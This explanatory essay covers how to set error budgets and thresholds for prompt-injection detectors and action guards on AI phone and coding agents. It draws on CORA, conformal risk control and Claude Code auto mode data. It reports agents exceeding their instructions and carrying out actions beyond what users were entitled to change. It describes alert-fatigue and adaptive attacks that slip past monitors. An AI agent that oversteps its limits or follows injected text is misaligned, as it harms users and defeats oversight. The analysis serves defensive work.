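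In the model, an attacker could also exploit the user's fatigue. When the guard flagged 88% of routine actions, a malicious action placed after 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. When the guard flagged 26%, that chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. On a phone, an attacker could post many harmless reviews worded to set off the detector, so that the user would already have dismissed a run of warnings before the agent reached the real injection.

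## Can one threshold keep both errors within budget?

An error budget is a preset limit on how often a detector may make one kind of error, along with enough testing to show that the detector stays below that limit. A phone maker needs one budget for missed attacks and another for false alarms. Moving the detector's threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so there may be no threshold that meets both budgets.

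### Reading a page and sending money

If a developer knew what each error costs, the threshold would follow from arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that a screen or action involves an injection. Flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*C*_false on average, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Passing it costs *pC*_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

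Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general form of this rule and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. It should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 23%, and a $5,000 payment if the probability exceeds 2.3%.

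By the same reasoning, a phone agent needs different thresholds for reading and spending. In a hypothetical example, wrongly hiding a review does one unit of harm. Missing an injection at that stage does only four, because the agent may ignore the text and a later check may still catch the problem, so the threshold is 20%. Before a payment, a needless question also does one unit of harm, but a miss does 999, so the threshold is 0.1%. Using 20% for both would let through many suspicious payments, while using 0.1% for both would hide many harmless reviews.

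These thresholds are true probabilities, which a classifier's scores usually aren't. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of injections and harmless texts, while real screens seldom contain an injection. Elkan shows how to correct the scores for this difference. If one real screen in 10,000 has an injection, the correction divides the odds by 9,999, so a score of 0.99 means a probability of about 1%. The 20% threshold becomes a score of 0.9996, and the 0.1% threshold becomes 0.91.

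The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed and that the injections still resemble those in training. This assumption can fail badly. When Biswas fixed each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate on one collection and then changed the kind of attack, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. A good calibration score doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch attacks either. One version of Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of 0.06 in a test where it gave real attacks an average probability of about 9%. Harmless texts made up 93% of that test, so a detector that gave every text a score of 7% would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish attacks from harmless texts.

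### CORA's risk score

A developer who doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can still use them to rank actions, then choose a threshold by counting errors on labelled examples. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, April 2026) applied this idea to phone agents.

CORA leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action before the phone carries it out. A model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1. Because it scores the specific action, it can give "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" different scores when both are on the same screen. If the score is at or below the threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, writes an explanation and chooses whether to ask the user, send the agent back to reconsider, or abort.

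CORA also freezes the user's goal once the user has clarified it. Both models treat any text on the screen as evidence about the situation, never as an instruction. If a review contains an instruction to change the delivery address, the Guardian compares that action with the user's original request to have a charger sent home.

### How CORA chooses the threshold

The user or phone maker picks a budget α, such as 1%, for harmful actions that the phone carries out. CORA then uses conformal risk control, a statistical method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, to convert the budget into a threshold. It needs a calibration set of *n* labelled actions that played no part in training. Let *K*(τ) be the number of harmful actions in that set with scores at or below τ, which are the ones that would get through. CORA chooses the largest τ for which

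(*K*(τ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and gets through. With 1,999 calibration actions and a 1% budget, *K* can be at most 19, so CORA raises the threshold as far as it can without letting through more than 19 harmful actions. With 99 calibration actions, *K* has to be zero. With fewer, even *K* = 0 gives more than 1%, so no threshold qualifies. For a 0.01% budget, the minimum is 9,999 calibration actions.

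The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration actions and the next action were equally likely to come in any order. If we knew all *n* + 1 labels, we could choose a threshold so that at most a share α of the actions would be harmful and get through. The next action is as likely as any other to be one of these, so the chance that it is harmful and gets through is at most α. CORA doesn't have the last label and treats that action as harmful, which makes its threshold at least as strict as the one chosen with every label, so it can't let more harm through.

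*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as future actions, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the budget. With 99 cases and a 1% budget, CORA would put the threshold just below the lowest-scoring harmful action. If no scores are tied and well over 1% of proposed actions are harmful, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the installed threshold stays within budget needs about 300 cases, the same number as for a test with no misses.

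### Results on both kinds of error

To test CORA, Feng and colleagues built Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. Only 50 of the harmful tasks involve injections, mostly in banners and pop-ups. In another 50, the user asks for something harmful, and in the last 50, the agent makes a dangerous mistake. Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on MobileRisk, the 204 Android runs that Sun and colleagues had used to test OS-Sentinel.

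| Test | Harm that got through | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-Harm, harmful tasks | 4.37% of all actions | 19.23% of actions, needed or not |
| Phone-Harm, harmless tasks | None possible | 0.42% of actions, all needless |
| MobileRisk | 24 of 102 unsafe runs (23.5%) | 55 of 102 safe runs (53.92%) |

Two of the benchmark's measures have misleading names. "Over-intervention" counts every action sent to the Diagnostician, including harmful ones that should go there, so only the 0.42% on harmless tasks is a false-positive rate. "Goal achievement", on which CORA scored 79.80%, is the share of actions the system carried out, whether or not the user's task succeeded.

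Intervening on 0.42% of actions would affect about 6% of 15-action tasks if the errors were independent, though some of those interventions would only make the agent reconsider. The 53.92% on MobileRisk is far higher, and counting runs instead of actions can't explain most of the gap. The safe runs are probably harder to judge, since half of them are corrected versions of unsafe ones. On this set, CORA's trained and calibrated guard did about as well as OS-Sentinel with GPT-4o, an older monitor made of fixed rules and a prompted model. CORA flagged 78 unsafe runs and 55 safe ones, while OS-Sentinel flagged 78 and 56.

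Comparisons between systems on Phone-Harm are unreliable. The base agent, AutoGLM, had a harm rate of 3.58% with no guard, which is lower than CORA's 4.37% and already within a 5% budget. Adding a keyword filter apparently raised the rate to 24.37%, although a filter that only blocks actions shouldn't create harmful ones. The runs or the way harm was counted must have differed between systems.

In separate tests on 1,075 held-out actions, freezing the user's goal cut the share of harmful actions carried out from 5.58% to 1.30%, with the threshold fixed at 0.7. With a 5% budget, the calibration rule chose a threshold of 0.952, which let through 2.42%. But in the test of the Diagnostician, the same threshold let through 5.67%, which is over budget. The share of actions carried out was also higher, at 93.30% instead of 89.95%. The most likely explanation is that the Diagnostician released some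 actions that the Guardian had stopped, since the guarantee covers only the threshold and not later steps. If both tests used the same actions, nearly all of those the Diagnostician released were harmful.

### What the budget leaves out

CORA's budget limits harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. That share is a product:

harmful actions carried out = share of proposed actions that are harmful × miss rate.

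If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, carrying out every action gives a harmful-action rate of 0.1%, which is within a 1% budget. With a large enough calibration set, CORA's rule would choose a threshold that stops nothing, and the guarantee would hold even though every harmful action was missed. Limiting misses to 10% of harmful actions would require a budget of 0.01%, which is why 9,999 calibration cases are needed, only about ten of them harmful.

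Calibrating on harmful actions alone avoids this problem, because α then limits the miss rate itself. Capping that rate at 10% requires at least nine harmful actions, and capping it at 1% requires at least 99. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a similar method on software that marks growths in images of the gut. They aimed to miss at most 10% of the relevant pixels and missed 9.87% on average over 1,000 random splits of the data. A phone maker would have to collect hijacked actions that resemble the ones real attackers cause.

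An overall budget can also hide failures in the few places where they matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) criticises CORA and similar methods for this. It splits each tool call into fields, such as the recipient and the text of an email. If a share *r* of all fields name a recipient or account, an overall budget α allows a violation rate of up to α/*r* in those fields. In the paper's data *r* was about 12%, so a 1% budget could allow violations in about 8% of them. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a system with a 10% budget let through violations in 2.9% of all fields, but it let through every attacked recipient or account.

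The proposed remedy is to set a separate threshold and budget for each kind of field. In a replay of recorded AgentDojo and InjecAgent runs, this cut the attack success rate from 39.7% to zero, but it also blocked or altered 30.6% of harmless fields. The task success rate fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected flagged calls, and to 25.2% when it restored the user's own values where possible. The calibration sets also held at most 22 passwords or other credentials each, too few to support a 1% budget for credentials alone.

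### New apps and new attacks

Exchangeability fails whenever actions on users' phones follow a different distribution from the calibration actions. If the mix of apps differs, CORA can correct for this by reweighting the calibration actions. Suppose shopping apps supply 10% of the calibration actions but 40% of the actions on users' phones. CORA would count each shopping action four times and every other action two-thirds of a time. This requires a record of which apps people use, but no new labels. It also requires more calibration cases, because the next action might carry the largest weight. With a top weight of 4 and an average of 1, the smallest possible budget is 4/(*n* + 4), so a 1% budget needs 396 cases instead of 99.

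Reweighting can't help with an app that is missing from the calibration set, because the set has no examples from that app to weight more heavily. It also doesn't help when a shop redesigns its checkout and the Guardian starts scoring the same actions differently. Feng and colleagues also cap the weights for stability, and they don't claim the result keeps the original guarantee.

An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by searching for injections that lead to low-scoring actions. The app is the same, so its weight doesn't change. *ConfGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that maintain industrial machines, acknowledges that for this reason its conformal intervals carry no guarantee under attack.

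Rahman and colleagues give a bound on the damage. If the threshold stays fixed while the cases change, the harm rate is at most

α + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the old cases and the new ones. Suppose injections cause one action in 1,000, and attackers replace every injection with a new kind. Only 0.1% of the cases have changed, so a 1% budget becomes 1.1% at worst. This is little comfort, because 1.1% leaves room for every attack to succeed. If the developer had calibrated on attacks alone, TV could be close to 1 and the bound would be worthless.

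Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attack restores the guarantee until the attacker changes tactics again, but it may mean blocking or altering many harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks in which the detector could no longer find the attacker's value word for word in the untrusted text. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Recalibration still held violations to 0.04%, well within a 2% budget, but it did so by blocking or altering 84% of harmless fields.

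### A deployed safeguard with both error rates

Few safeguards in public use have published figures for both errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both for a coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's commands in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs, so injected text in those outputs can't reach it directly. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful for a second stage to reason about.

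| | False positives (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data thefts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In these 52 actions, the agent had exceeded its instructions while trying to help, with no attacker involved. When the classifier missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

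Anthropic could accept some false alarms because each one does little harm. The agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task, and the user hears about refusals only after three in a row or 20 in a session. In the cost rule, this lowers *C*_false, which justifies a stricter threshold.

Anthropic reported further tests in August. After the AI safety startup Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't report a new false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether the stronger classifier also flags more harmless actions. In a separate test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But Anthropic's recent models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

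Claude Code's checker did worse in an independent test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code 128 operations tasks, such as clearing out old files. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. These tasks were much harder than Anthropic's sample of everyday work because the requests often left the limits unstated. Of the 143 improper actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

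The researchers then added one statement of the agent's limits to each request, for example that it may delete only the user's own files, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
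| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which changing the threshold could not have done. The stated limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so real users would see a smaller gain because they have to think of the limits themselves. Replacing the checker with a stronger model didn't bring the same improvement. Codex and Qwen Code missed about as many actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the new model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

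### A worked budget for a phone agent

The table lists error ceilings and pass marks that a phone maker might commit to before testing. The ceilings are invented for illustration. Meeting the pass marks gives 95% confidence that the true error rates are below the ceilings, if the test cases are independent.

| Error | Ceiling | Test data | Pass mark | Attacker | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
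| Classifier misses an injection on a screen | 20% of injections the agent sees | Injections from families absent from training, posted inside real apps | At most 48 misses in 300 | None; fixed set | A new version of the classifier, or a new family of attacks |
| System interrupts a harmless task | 1% of tasks | Ordinary tasks in all permitted apps, one from each user | At most 4 interruptions in 1,000 | None | A new or redesigned app |
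| System needlessly holds a payment, message or address change | 5% of such actions | Legitimate actions, including first-time payees and new addresses | At most 8 holds in 300 | None | A change to the agent or its rules |
| Agent carries out a harmful action | 1% of complete attacks | 300 separate scenarios on test phones | No successes in 300 | Has a test account, knows the design and sees each outcome; 100 attempts per scenario | A stronger attacking model, an update to the agent, or a real incident |

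The ceilings use different units because they limit different kinds of error. The first can be loose because a missed injection on one screen may have no consequences. The last ceiling treats a complete attack as one trial, however many attempts it takes, for the reasons given in the discussion of repeated attempts.

The second and third ceilings also interact. If one task in ten ends in a payment, message or address change, needless holds on 5% of those actions would interrupt 0.5% of all tasks. That is half of the 1% allowance, which leaves only the other half for interruptions caused by the classifier flagging screens.

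The last row takes the most runs to test, up to 30,000. CORA's runs took 110 seconds on average. At that speed the test would take 38 days on one emulated phone, or about a day on 40. The phone maker would need to repeat it whenever a much better attacking model came out.

### When no threshold meets both ceilings

The miss ceiling sets the highest threshold a detector may use, and the false-alarm ceiling sets the lowest. If the lowest is above the highest, no threshold satisfies both ceilings. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to several risks at once by taking the strictest of the thresholds, but this works only when a stricter threshold lowers every risk, and here it raises one of them.

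The figures for PromptShield suggest that phone makers will often be in this position. At the false-positive rate that keeps interruptions to 1% of tasks, the largest PromptShield detector would have missed at least 35% of attacks, far above the 20% in the table, and those attacks were static.

The phone maker can then narrow what the agent may do. If the agent can send orders only to addresses the user has already saved, a hostile review can't divert a parcel to the attacker, even if the classifier misses it. A miss then does much less harm, so the classifier can use a higher threshold and hide fewer harmless reviews. The drawback is that the user has to type in each new address by hand. Anthropic takes this approach in Claude Code with what it calls hard denies. Claude Code's classifier never approves sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto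 mode or run the command personally.

The alternative to a ban is to let the agent prepare the action and require the user to confirm it. This is less disruptive than a ban when the action is common and the user can judge it at a glance, as with an order going to an unfamiliar street. Confirmation protects users less when they approve out of habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, or when they can't check the claim behind the request. For a bank transfer to an account that arrived in a message, it is safer for the agent to fill in nothing and leave the payment to the user.
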